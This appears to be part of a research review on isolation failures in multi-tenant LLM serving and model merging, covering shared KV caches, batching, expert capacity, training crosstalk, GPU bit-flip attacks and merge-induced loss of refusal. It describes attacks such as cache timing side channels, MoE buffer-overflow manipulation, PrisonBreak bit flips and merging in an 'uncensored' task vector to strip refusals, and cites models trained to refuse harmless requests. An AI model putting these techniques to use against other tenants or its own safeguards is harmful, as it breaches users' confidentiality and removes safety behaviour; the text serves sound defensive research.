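SGLang version 0.5.20 adds an adapter identifier to its storage key. This worked in the simplest case, where Song and colleagues ran two opposed sentiment adapters on 200 reviews. Neither adapter loaded anything from the other, and accuracy was 92% with or without the shared store. The new version also uses the salt, which version 0.5.8 did not use in the shared store.

The identifier depends on the adapter's name and file path, not its contents. When the researchers replaced an adapter's weights without renaming the file, the new adapter reused 5,376 tokens of the old one's cached results and its replies changed. Both sets of weights would usually belong to the same tenant, so this is more a problem of stale data than of interference. It could still matter for safety, because a tenant that replaces a faulty adapter with a safer one might keep getting results computed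 under the faulty one. The software version also still treats different base weights as the same if they share a name. A fix by Song and colleagues closed these gaps in their tests.

The vLLM connectors they examined had no comparable fix. Their runtime tests used an old version, vLLM 0.9.2; *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) had tested version 0.26.0 a month earlier. The measured error rates may not apply to newer versions, so operators running them should check what their connector puts in the cache key.

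A shared cache can also breach confidentiality by revealing what other tenants have written, without changing their replies. The model starts replying sooner when a prompt is cached, so an attacker can send a guess and time the response. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, Addagada measured a wait of 33 milliseconds when the text was cached and 150 when it was not. An attacker who knows a company's template can check with one request whether a particular account number has appeared in it. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that adding random delays is a poor defence, because the attacker can repeat the test until a statistical difference emerges. A salt prevents this attack within a single engine, but the audited vLLM connectors discard it. Song and colleagues could therefore time requests from a different machine and identify a victim's prompt among 100 candidates 93% of the time.

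### Sharing a cache between adapters on purpose

Some engineers deliberately reuse cached results across adapters. An AI agent system may use one adapter for planning, another for calling tools and a third for checking the result, all working on the same long document. In *ForkKV*, Wang, Ren and Gui (2026) calculate that 16 adapters processing the same text of about 32,000 tokens with Llama3-8B need 64 GB of memory if each keeps its own cache. Sharing most of the cache reduces the total to about 5 GB. These studies measure how much the sharing reduces quality.

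In *LRAgent*, Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026) explain why reusing a cache under the wrong adapter can be surprisingly harmful. Two caches can be almost identical overall and still differ in the small part that makes each adapter useful. They compared the value vectors that different adapters produced from the same text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity was 0.96 for the full vectors but 0.05 for the part that each adapter had added.

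*ForkKV* and *LRAgent* therefore share only part of the cache. In the notation used earlier, the adapted model computes Wx + BAx. The systems store Wx once for all adapters and the much smaller Ax separately for each adapter, and they multiply Ax by B when needed. This is still an approximation because x depends on the adapter after the first layer, so the shared Wx is slightly wrong for every adapter except the one it was computed with.

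Wang and colleagues compared this method with full reuse, in which one adapter reuses another's entire cache, as it would in an accidental match. Rajput tested a different kind of full reuse, in which adapters on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, read a cache that the base model had computed. The table gives scores out of 100. HotpotQA tests question answering and APIGen tests tool use.

| Study and test | Own cache | Full reuse | Partial sharing |
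|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.6 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama3-8B, APIGen | 39.8 | 17.8 | 38.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 57.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, APIGen | 92.3 | 90.1 | 91.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 70.9 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B, APIGen | 94.6 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
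| Rajput, GSM8K | 54.4 | 49.8 | – |
| Rajput, HotpotQA, 2,000 tokens | 69.4 | 62.8 | – |
| Rajput, HotpotQA, 8,000 tokens | 72.5 | 67.9 | – |

Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 5.4 points from full reuse and 0.7 from partial sharing. Most of the 5.4-point loss comes from Llama3-8B's collapse on tool use. Without that result, the average is 2.1 points. Full reuse can be nearly harmless for one model and ruinous for another, so an operator has to test each combination it plans to use.

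Rajput's losses on GSM8K are also less certain than they appear in the table. The loss shrank from 4.6 points to 3.0 when the model could write longer answers, and to 0.8 with an adapter trained from a different random start. Neither smaller loss was statistically significant. Reusing the cache cut the wait for the first token of a reply to an 8,000-token prompt from 486 to 30 milliseconds.

Other designs limit the loss or avoid it. *DroidSpeak*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, lets one fine-tuned model reuse another's cache but recomputes the layers that matter most for accuracy. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, use adapters that take effect only after a special token sequence. Everything before that sequence has the same keys and values as in the base model, so adapters can share it without approximation.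 *ICaRus* (2026) gets a similar result by freezing the part of the model that produces the cache and training only the part that reads it. Sharing under these last two designs doesn't undermine isolation, because each tenant's own model would have computed the same vectors.

This research mostly tests whether answers stay accurate. *KVShareArena* (2026), a benchmark for cache-sharing methods, measures quality and resource use and leaves security to future work. It does warn that a model using a cache written by another party can't easily check whether that party has altered it.

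### Refusals under a foreign cache

Accuracy is a poor guide to what happens to refusals. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to show 12 behaviours. Some were habits, such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests, some were harmful or undesirable tendencies, such as giving bad medical advice, and the rest were skills, such as extracting structured data. The researchers then had the base model generate replies from the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model from the base model's.

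Skills depended mostly on the model that generated the reply, but refusal depended mostly on the model that produced the cache. The base model began refusing harmless requests when it used the cache of a model fine-tuned to refuse them, and the fine-tuned model largely stopped refusing when it used the base model's cache. A provider that shares caches between adapters could therefore see little change in scores on ordinary tasks and not notice that refusals had changed.

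If a store's key leaves out the adapter, a tenant using the plain base model could receive another tenant's cached results. Loos and Eberle tested several versions of this situation. The version closest to an accidental match replaces the cache for every prompt token except the last, because a model must process at least one token itself before replying. Refusal and the other habits generally still transferred in this version, but harmful tendencies did not transfer on the two Qwen models. Bad medical advice did transfer to Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers also replaced the cache for the reply as it was being written, which a shared prompt cache would not do. The base model then gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model with its own cache.

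In practice, cache matches will often cover only the system prompt, because users ask different questions, but that may be enough to change behaviour. Loos and Eberle found that a few tokens had most of the influence, including some in the system prompt and in the standard formatting around messages. They also describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2026) on models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. Replacing the cache for everything before the user's question with the base model's cache made these models behave well again. Another model's cache can make a tenant's model safer or more dangerous, depending on which model produced it.

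Loos and Eberle did not test whether models refuse harmful requests, the behaviour that matters most for safety. They do warn that running a fine-tuned model on a base model's cache can remove intended safety behaviour, citing *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which examines safety problems when models share caches. Their results also depend on how the tenant trained its model. With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the trained weights alone could produce the habits.

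Research on compressed caches offers indirect evidence about harmful requests. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured refusals in 11 models after storing each model's own cache at lower precision. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was only 3% worse. They attribute this to the few internal directions that control refusal, where even a small error can do damage. The experiments didn't involve another tenant's adapter, but they show that small changes to cached vectors can weaken refusals without much effect on general quality.

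Song and colleagues' sentiment results make it plausible that one tenant's adapter could change another's decision to refuse, which is also a judgement about the prompt, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen. The researchers trained the sentiment adapters to disagree about every review, whereas most tenants' adapters probably agree that a model should refuse to help build a bomb. The risk is more worrying when one tenant has trained its adapter to comply with everything and its prompts begin with the same text as another tenant's. Even then, the effect might not last through a harmful answer, because the answer may run to hundreds of words, all processed by the second tenant's own adapter, whereas a sentiment label is a single word.

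## Experiments on shared batches, training runs and hardware

Even when every cache lookup is correct, a tenant's replies can depend on what other traffic is on the server. Measurements so far suggest this rarely changes whether the model refuses a request. The more serious failures come from mistakes in training software and from attackers who can corrupt the server's memory.

### Rounding and batch size

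Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A GPU adds up thousands of numbers for each entry in a matrix product. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order of addition depends on the batch size. When there are many requests, each core can compute complete sums. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results. Adding in a different order changes the rounding, so a request's result can change slightly with the batch size, even though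 no information passes between requests. Other tenants affect the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is.

The change matters when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token, and still got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout. *LLM-42* (2026) says such software is mostly used for debugging and verification because it is slower, although *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a version with little slowdown.

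Most services therefore don't isolate their tenants under the strict definition. But a tenant that floods the server with requests changes only the batch size, and has no obvious way to choose which of another tenant's replies will change or how they will change.

### Whether refusals change

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, directly tested how batching affects safety. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32, at temperature 0. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias, and the comparison prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

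An automatic scorer flagged 0.51% of the safety results as changing with batch size, compared with 0.14% of the others. Kadadekar then checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real. The rest were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that was scored incorrectly. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

In a larger test of 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, but the scoring was automatic, so the true rates may be lower. Safety results were no more fragile than other results, and more of them changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). Models whose wording varied most with batch size also had the most changes in safety results, so an operator could find fragile models by comparing their ordinary replies across batch sizes.

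These tests varied the batch size. Another test kept it at eight and varied the other requests in the batch, which comes closer to testing whether a particular neighbour matters. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the test could only detect a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate above. He could confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 safety results that changed, 28 became less safe, but if a model refuses most harmful requests to begin with, most changes can only go in that direction.

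Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose results had appeared to change. In the standard version of vLLM, 22 results changed again, but none did with a fixed order of addition. This is good evidence that rounding caused the changes, at least on that software and those three small models.

The effect is probably minor for most tenants. Services usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same borderline request can be refused once and answered the next time, even on an otherwise empty server. The rate could still matter at scale. If 0.16% held for a million harmful requests, 1,600 results would change, some for the better.

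*Safety in Batches?* (2026) concerns a different kind of batching. It reports that putting several questions into one prompt, which the model reads as a single input, weakens refusals. Requests that only share a GPU batch remain separate inputs.

### When tenants compete for experts

Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each of their specialized parts, called experts, can take from one batch:

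capacity = C × k × (tokens in the batch) / n

Here n is the number of experts, k is the number of experts each token uses, and C sets how unevenly tokens can be spread across experts. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and two tenants each send a request with two tokens routed to it. In the simplest scheme, the first request's tokens fill the expert and the second request's tokens skip it, so the second tenant's result depends on the first tenant's text.

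*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes an attack on Mixtral-8×7B that changes the answer to a victim's prompt by altering other prompts in the same batch. The victim's prompt was "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", and the attacker controlled the other seven. The batch contained 96 tokens, and each expert could take up to 38. The attacker changed tokens at random and kept any change that made the right answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, and the model's most likely answer had changed from 2 to 1.

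The attacker needed to see the model's output probabilities, share every batch with the victim and put the victim's prompt last. The attack failed when the victim came first, when the server shuffled the batch, and when each expert had room for at least half the tokens. Mixtral doesn't limit the number of tokens per expert by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add a limit. They used a version of the model without instruction training and did not test refusals.

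Without a capacity limit, ordinary routing keeps requests separate. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) describes the standard design, in which each token goes to its chosen experts and each expert processes it independently. An operator still has to deal with overloaded experts but can do so without dropping tokens. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes one way to do this, by spreading the work over several copies of an expert.

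Some proposals for faster serving would make tenants depend on each other again. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) drops excess tokens from overloaded experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) reduces the number of different experts a batch uses, because most of the time is spent fetching their weights from memory.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) describes a system that loads only a fixed number of experts for the whole batch. For each expert, the system estimates how much every token's result would change without it, adds up these estimates, and loads the experts with the highest totals. A token whose preferred expert is missing uses the next best one available. Suppose there is room for one more expert, and fifteen coding requests would each lose 1 unit of accuracy without expert A, while one chemistry request would lose 5 without expert B. The system loads A, since 15 is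 more than 5, and the chemistry request loses the most accuracy.

With a generous limit, the method made one Qwen3 model 60% faster and lowered its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The eight benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, but not refusals. If the researchers ran each benchmark separately, as is usual, the requests in a batch were also more alike than requests from unrelated tenants would be. An operator that adopts such a method should test refusals in mixed batches, especially for tenants whose requests are unlike everyone else's.

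### Crosstalk in shared training

Besides each tenant's adapter, training software stores gradients, which record how each weight should change, and the data an optimizer uses to turn gradients into updates. If the software leaves any of this in place when it switches tenants, one tenant's training can affect another's.

Developers found two such faults in SkyRL, an open-source training system that can run a service with the same interface as Tinker. erictang000 (2026), in *Multi-LoRA Megatron + Tinker API*, added support for several tenants who take turns on the same GPUs. The first version swapped each tenant's weights and optimizer data in and out but left the gradients in place:

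1. The system computes tenant A's gradients from A's examples.
2. It switches to tenant B, clears the gradients and computes B's.
3. It switches back to A's weights, but the memory still holds B's gradients.
4. It updates A's adapter using B's gradients.

A's own examples have no effect on that update. If B were training a model to comply with harmful requests, this fault could make A's model less likely to refuse them, even if nobody changed A's data.

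The second fault was in how the optimizer, Adam, counted its updates. Adam applies a correction that depends on this count, but the tenants shared one counter, so each tenant's updates advanced it for the others. With Adam's usual settings, a first update is about a quarter smaller if the counter stands at 2 instead of 1. The developers tested this by giving two new adapters the same data, which should have produced identical losses (the errors that training tries to reduce). On a model with 4 billion parameters, the losses differed by up to 0.217 within three steps. After the fix, they matched to the last digit, whether the tenants alternated or trained one after the other.

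Neither fault was easy to notice. Before fixing them, erictang000 compared two adapters trained together with one trained on a separate server, and the results looked almost identical. An AI code reviewer then warned of the gradient problem. An early automated test missed the counter problem because it allowed losses to differ by up to 0.01, and on the tiny model it used, they differed by only 0.00017. The final test requires exact equality. The developers fixed both faults before adding the feature to the main version of SkyRL in May 2026, so the faults aren't evidence that any customer's model was harmed.

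A list of separate components is therefore weak evidence of isolation. In *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026), ModelScope promises "complete isolation" in its Twinkle system because each tenant has its own adapter weights, optimizer and loss function. SkyRL's first version also kept each tenant's weights and most of its optimizer data separate. Thinking Machines explains how Tinker's users share machines but does not describe a test for crosstalk. A customer could train the same adapter twice and compare the results, but rounding alone might cause small differences. The customer also can't control who else is training, so the provider is much better placed to run the test.

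### Bit flips in shared memory

Attackers can also cause memory faults even when the software has no bug. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes how this technique spread to GPUs. GPUHammer demonstrated it on graphics cards with GDDR6 memory in 2025. GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach then used bit flips to corrupt page tables, which record where each program's data is. GPUThor worked on a GPU with error-correcting memory, a common defence.

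In a common 16-bit format, a single bit flip can change a weight from 0.5 to 32,768 if it hits the highest bit of the exponent. Most random flips do little damage because models tolerate some errors, so an attacker has to choose the bits carefully. An attack called PrisonBreak made safety-trained models comply with harmful requests by flipping at most 25 bits in their weights, and its developers demonstrated it on real GPU memory. If many adapters share one base model, a flip in the base weights could affect all of their owners until the operator reloads the model.

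These attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same physical hardware as the victim's model, and the memory must be vulnerable to bit flips. PrisonBreak also requires knowing which bits to flip. A customer who can only upload an adapter and send requests normally can't run such a program. The risk is greater where a cloud company lets customers run their own code on a shared machine.

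BlockJack attacks the table that vLLM uses to find stored keys and values. Each entry is the number of a memory block that holds the keys and values for 16 tokens. Flipping one bit can change a 5 (101 in binary) into a 7 (111), and if block 7 belongs to another tenant, the model uses that tenant's text in place of part of the original prompt. An attacker who changes their own entry can get a reply that reveals the victim's text, while one who changes the victim's entry can use their own text to alter the victim's reply.

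Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats. The model's normal reply warned of a possible heart attack and recommended immediate care. When the model instead processed the attacker's description of mild chest pain after eating, its reply discussed food and stress and suggested seeing a professional, without mentioning urgency.

The researchers simulated the fault in 248 medical scenarios on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the question, depending on the model and on which of five AI judges scored them. The judges disagreed considerably, with estimates ranging from 5.2% to 31.9% for the same replies from the smallest Llama model. Advice became less urgent almost as often when the attacker's text was about an unrelated complaint,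 so much of the harm may come from losing the description of the patient's own symptoms. In another test, redirecting a different set of blocks made the model refuse a harmless question about flu. The researchers did not test whether the attack could make a model comply with a harmful request.

The physical test was much more limited. Wang and colleagues attacked a copy of vLLM that ran on a CPU rather than a GPU and served a 1-billion-parameter model. In 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each, they altered the victim's reply in 8 out of 10 and revealed the victim's text in 3 out of 10. But they used privileged software to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory, and they paused vLLM while they flipped the bits. Without that software, they moved the table to the right place in only 36 of 302 attempts.

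A real attacker would also have to time the flip correctly and predict which block held the right text. On a busy server that has already used every block, the researchers' method cannot predict the block exactly, so an attack might hit a random tenant or do nothing. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026. They wrote a patch that compares each entry with a separate record before using it. In the researchers' tests, the patch rejected the corrupted entries.

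### Slowdowns

Most research on interference between adapters is about speed. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, served adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 together on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than when the server handled the same number of requests, all for rank-8 adapters. The software sizes its calculations for the largest adapter in the batch, so one tenant's large adapter slows down requests for other tenants' small ones.

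Delays can also rise suddenly when tenants use more adapters than fit in the GPU's memory. *CLIMB* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues) found that, on a workload designed to cause this, the slowest 1% of priority requests waited at least 38.7 seconds for their first token. Holding back requests for adapters that weren't yet loaded cut that wait to 13.1 seconds. For training jobs, *tLoRA* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that combining them carelessly can make each one slower than if it ran alone.

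These results don't show any loss of safety, since a slow refusal is still a refusal. A delay could matter if the tenant's application stops waiting for a safety check and shows the user an unchecked answer, but the tenant can prevent that by having the application withhold unchecked answers.

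## Experiments on merging models when nobody intends harm

Merging almost always causes some interference, and its effect on refusals matters most. If the base model and every contributor's model reliably refuse harmful requests, the merged model usually refuses plain harmful requests about as often as they do. Refusal weakens when one contributor's model has already lost it, or when only one of the merged models supplied it.

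### One unsafe parent

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues merged models specialized in particular skills into a safety-trained model. They then used Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, to label the merged models' replies to a fixed set of prompts. The merged models gained the specialists' skills, but if one parent was misaligned, they also gained some of its willingness to give harmful answers.

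The harm from merging in one unsafe model depends on how strongly the user mixes it in. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To each model they added one task vector, taken from either a maths adapter or a public "uncensored" version of the same model, whose makers had removed its tendency to refuse. They used four merging methods and five values of the scaling factor λ, from 0.2 to 1. Two automatic judges scored the replies to 400 HarmBench requests, and a reply counted as harmful only if both flagged it. On a sample of 100 replies, this rule agreed with the researchers' own labels 84% of the time.

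Before merging, Qwen complied with 20% of the requests. With the uncensored task vector added, it complied with 26% at λ = 0.2, 46% at 0.6 and about 61% at 1. Results from the four merging methods differed by at most 3.5 points, so λ mattered far more than the choice of method.

Each of these merges adds one contributor's changes to a chat model. The results therefore show the effect of a single party's weights at partial or full strength, but not what happens when two parties' changes combine.

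### Merges of models that still refuse

The most direct evidence on two honest contributors comes from the control tests in a paper about an attack, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026). Zhe, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned six older chat models, including two versions of Llama 2, on each of five ordinary datasets: two of general instructions, two of coding tasks and one of school mathematics. For each chat model, they merged all ten pairs of the resulting models and sent the merged models plain harmful requests.

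In the main results, the harmful response rate without an attack was 0.0% for all six families of merged models. An appendix gives average rates between 0 and 0.04 on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. These are probably fractions, so the highest average would be 4%. The separate fine-tuned models also complied with almost no harmful requests. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), which introduced the TrojanMerge attack, also reports a low baseline rate of 1.9% before any tampering.

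These results are reassuring, but Zhe and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through its data at a low learning rate, so the parents had probably not moved far from the base. An average over ten pairs can also hide one bad pair, because nine pairs at 0% and one at 40% would average 4%. And if a model refuses blunt requests by a wide margin, a merge can remove much of that margin without changing any reply, as in the earlier toy example.

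Ma and colleagues used a harder set of requests, and their results depended on the base model. Adding the maths adapter to Qwen and Llama lowered the harmful response rate at every value of λ, to as little as 9% and 7% respectively. They don't regard this as a real safety benefit, because most of the improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and it largely disappeared when they checked whether the replies contained that text. A coding adapter raised Qwen's rate by four points to 24%, but with 400 requests that rise could be chance.

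Mistral differed from the other two models. It complied with 48% of the requests before merging, and merging in either task vector raised the rate to between 51% and 65%. The benign maths adapter raised it nearly as much as the uncensored model did. Ma and colleagues suggest that a weakly aligned model has shallow refusals that almost any change to the weights can erode. Their results fit this explanation, but Mistral is the only weakly aligned model of the three they tested.

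People who merge models from public collections usually combine more varied models than this. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, came closest to that practice. They took four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections of 2 to 12. Adding the task vectors improved average scores on 16 benchmarks, usually by less than 1%. TIES and Model Stock, which are more elaborate methods, produced models that scored about the same as the base.

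The settings may explain this for TIES. The method keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, discards those whose sign conflicts with the majority, and averages the rest. Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10% and multiplied the average by 0.1, which leaves very little of anyone's fine-tuning. The merged model probably refuses requests much like the base model does, but none of the 16 benchmarks measures refusal. We therefore have hardly any data on whether merging strangers' models makes them less safe, although we have good data on whether it makes them more capable.

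### Honest fine-tuning can weaken refusal

An honest contributor can unknowingly supply an unsafe parent model, because training on harmless examples can weaken refusal. Ma and colleagues trained an adapter on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Adding it to Qwen raised the harmful response rate from 20% to 28%. Models for technical fields can be even less safe. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues say in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that some of these models never receive explicit safety training and others lose part of it while learning their subject.

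How much refusal a model loses depends heavily on what it learns next. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, started from Llama-3-8B, a plain base model and not a chat model. They trained a LoRA adapter on general instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, after which the model refused 91.6% of harmful requests. They then continued training the safety adapter on one other task:

| Later training | Harmful requests refused |
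|---|---|
| None | 91.6% |
| School mathematics | 94.7% |
| Coding | 89.4% |
| Language understanding | 48.4% |

Zhang and colleagues think the large loss is probably due to the size of the language-understanding dataset, about 170,000 examples. The format may also matter, because the tasks are mostly multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and a model that has learned to answer everything briefly may stop refusing without giving much help. The test only counts refusals, so it can't distinguish a dangerous answer from a useless one.

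A contributor who fine-tunes a model for language understanding would see good scores on that task and might never send the model a harmful request. If somebody then merges the model with others, they also merge in the changes that weakened its refusals.

### When only one parent supplies the refusals

In the merges above, both parent models got their refusal behavior from the same chat model. Sometimes only one parent has been trained to refuse, for example because one party trained a safety adapter for a plain base model. The merge then has to preserve that refusal behavior like any other skill that one party contributes.

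Zhang and colleagues tested this by merging their safety adapter with adapters for language understanding, mathematics and coding. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 91.6% to between 74.1% and 84.4%, depending on the merging method. Adding the products BA gave the highest rate. Combining the B and A matrices separately, which creates the cross terms described earlier, gave 79.4%, and methods that discard part of each adapter gave 74% to 78%.

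The LoRI method is designed to prevent such losses. It sets each adapter's A matrix to random values and trains only B, which makes the changes from different adapters nearly orthogonal. The model refused 92.8% of harmful requests with the LoRI safety adapter alone and 86.6% in the best merge. That is slightly better than ordinary LoRA, but the six-point loss is consistent with the theoretical point that orthogonal changes can still interfere. LoRI worked much better when the researchers trained one adapter on safety and then on another task. With a version that trains only a tenth of B's entries, chosen separately for each task, the model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests afterwards, even when the later task was language understanding.

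The opposite can also happen, with refusal training overriding another party's safety work. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B, one to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. They then merged the two models, giving each equal weight, in four ways: TIES; a linear average; SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of parameters; and DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some of the changes made in training and enlarges the rest before applying TIES.

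| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

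The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of the ability to rate harm on a four-level scale, where guessing would get about 25% right. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, so the models had not learned directly opposing changes. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this loss to the difference in size. The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the rating model on about 9,000, and the refusal model's task vector was four to five times as large as the rating model's in every layer.

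To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. On its own, the new model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. The linear and SLERP merges each refused 58.8%, the TIES merge 69.2% and the DARE-TIES merge 29.2%. The DARE-TIES rate is almost the same as the original Gemma's, so that merge removed nearly all the benefit of the refusal training. Accuracy at rating harm recovered to 20.0% with DARE-TIES and stayed at 10.5% or below with the other methods.

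Dataset size therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't isolate its effect, because using less data also made the refusal model weaker on its own. If size matters, the party with the most training data may override the others without meaning to. In the first run that party was teaching refusal, but a large dataset that teaches a model to answer everything could presumably overwrite a small safety adapter in the same way.

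Some people merge a chat model with the base model it was trained from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to make chat models less overconfident, and they measured the effect on safety for two models. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for causing serious harm.

| Model | Chat weights | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP accuracy |
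|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 86.4 | 56.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 58.2 | 58.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50% | 43.3 | 58.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 43.2 | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 82.8 | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 58.1 | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 58.5 | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 60.3 | 60.8% |

Mixing 10% of Gemma's plain model into its chat version removed about two thirds of the gap between their safety scores. The merged model scored 76.2% on an instruction-following test, compared with 77.1% for the chat model, so a user who checked only ordinary performance would have noticed almost no change. Hazardous knowledge changed little, probably because the chat models had never lost it. Their safety training seems to have changed how they respond more than what they know.

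ToxiGen does not test refusal, and Gemma gets the same score, 43.2, as a plain model and in merges with up to 30% chat weights. Models that different are unlikely to behave identically, so the test may have a floor at that score. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that merging adds no new risk for the public, because no merge is less safe than a plain model that anyone can already download. This is only roughly true of their results, since every Qwen merge scored one to three points worse on toxicity than plain Qwen. The argument also offers little reassurance to a company that has been using the chat model and will compare the merge with that.

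### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the refusals are stored. Suppose two parties fine-tune the same safety-trained base model and somebody averages the results:

θ_merged = θ_base + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂

The base model's safety training stays at full strength, and each party's changes apply at half strength. If fine-tuning has slightly weakened refusal in both models, averaging may even repair some of the damage. Now suppose the base model has no safety training and one party's task vector, τ_safe, supplies all of it:

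θ_merged = θ_plain + ½τ_safe + ½τ₂

Averaging now halves the safety training itself. Zhe and colleagues tested the first arrangement and found almost no harmful replies, while the LoRI merges, which resemble the second, refused less often. The Gemma results show that the loss need not be proportional, since a small reduction in the chat weights lowered the safety score by far more than a tenth.

Neither addition nor averaging is always safer. Addition applies every task vector in full, so the total change to the base model can grow with each contributor. Averaging limits the total change and dilutes an unsafe parent, but it dilutes a safety adapter just as much. With ten contributors and equal weights, the safety adapter would have a tenth of its strength. A user could give it a larger weight, although that may reduce performance on the other tasks.

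The safety of the parent models explains most of the remaining difference between Hammoud and colleagues' warning and the near-zero rates in later controls. Hammoud and colleagues included misaligned parents, whereas Zhe and colleagues merged models that they had tested and found safe. Merging can also make a model safer if the other parent is safer. Song and Zheng cite research that used merging to restore refusals that fine-tuning had weakened.

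These experiments used old and small models, which limits how far we can generalize from them. None measured refusal in a merged model with more than 14 billion parameters, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. By late 2026, companies were releasing the weights of models with a trillion parameters. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier found that merging improved accuracy more, and more predictably, in larger models, but ran the safety tests only on the 7- and 12-billion-parameter models above. Larger models may also keep their refusals better, but none of these studies tested that.

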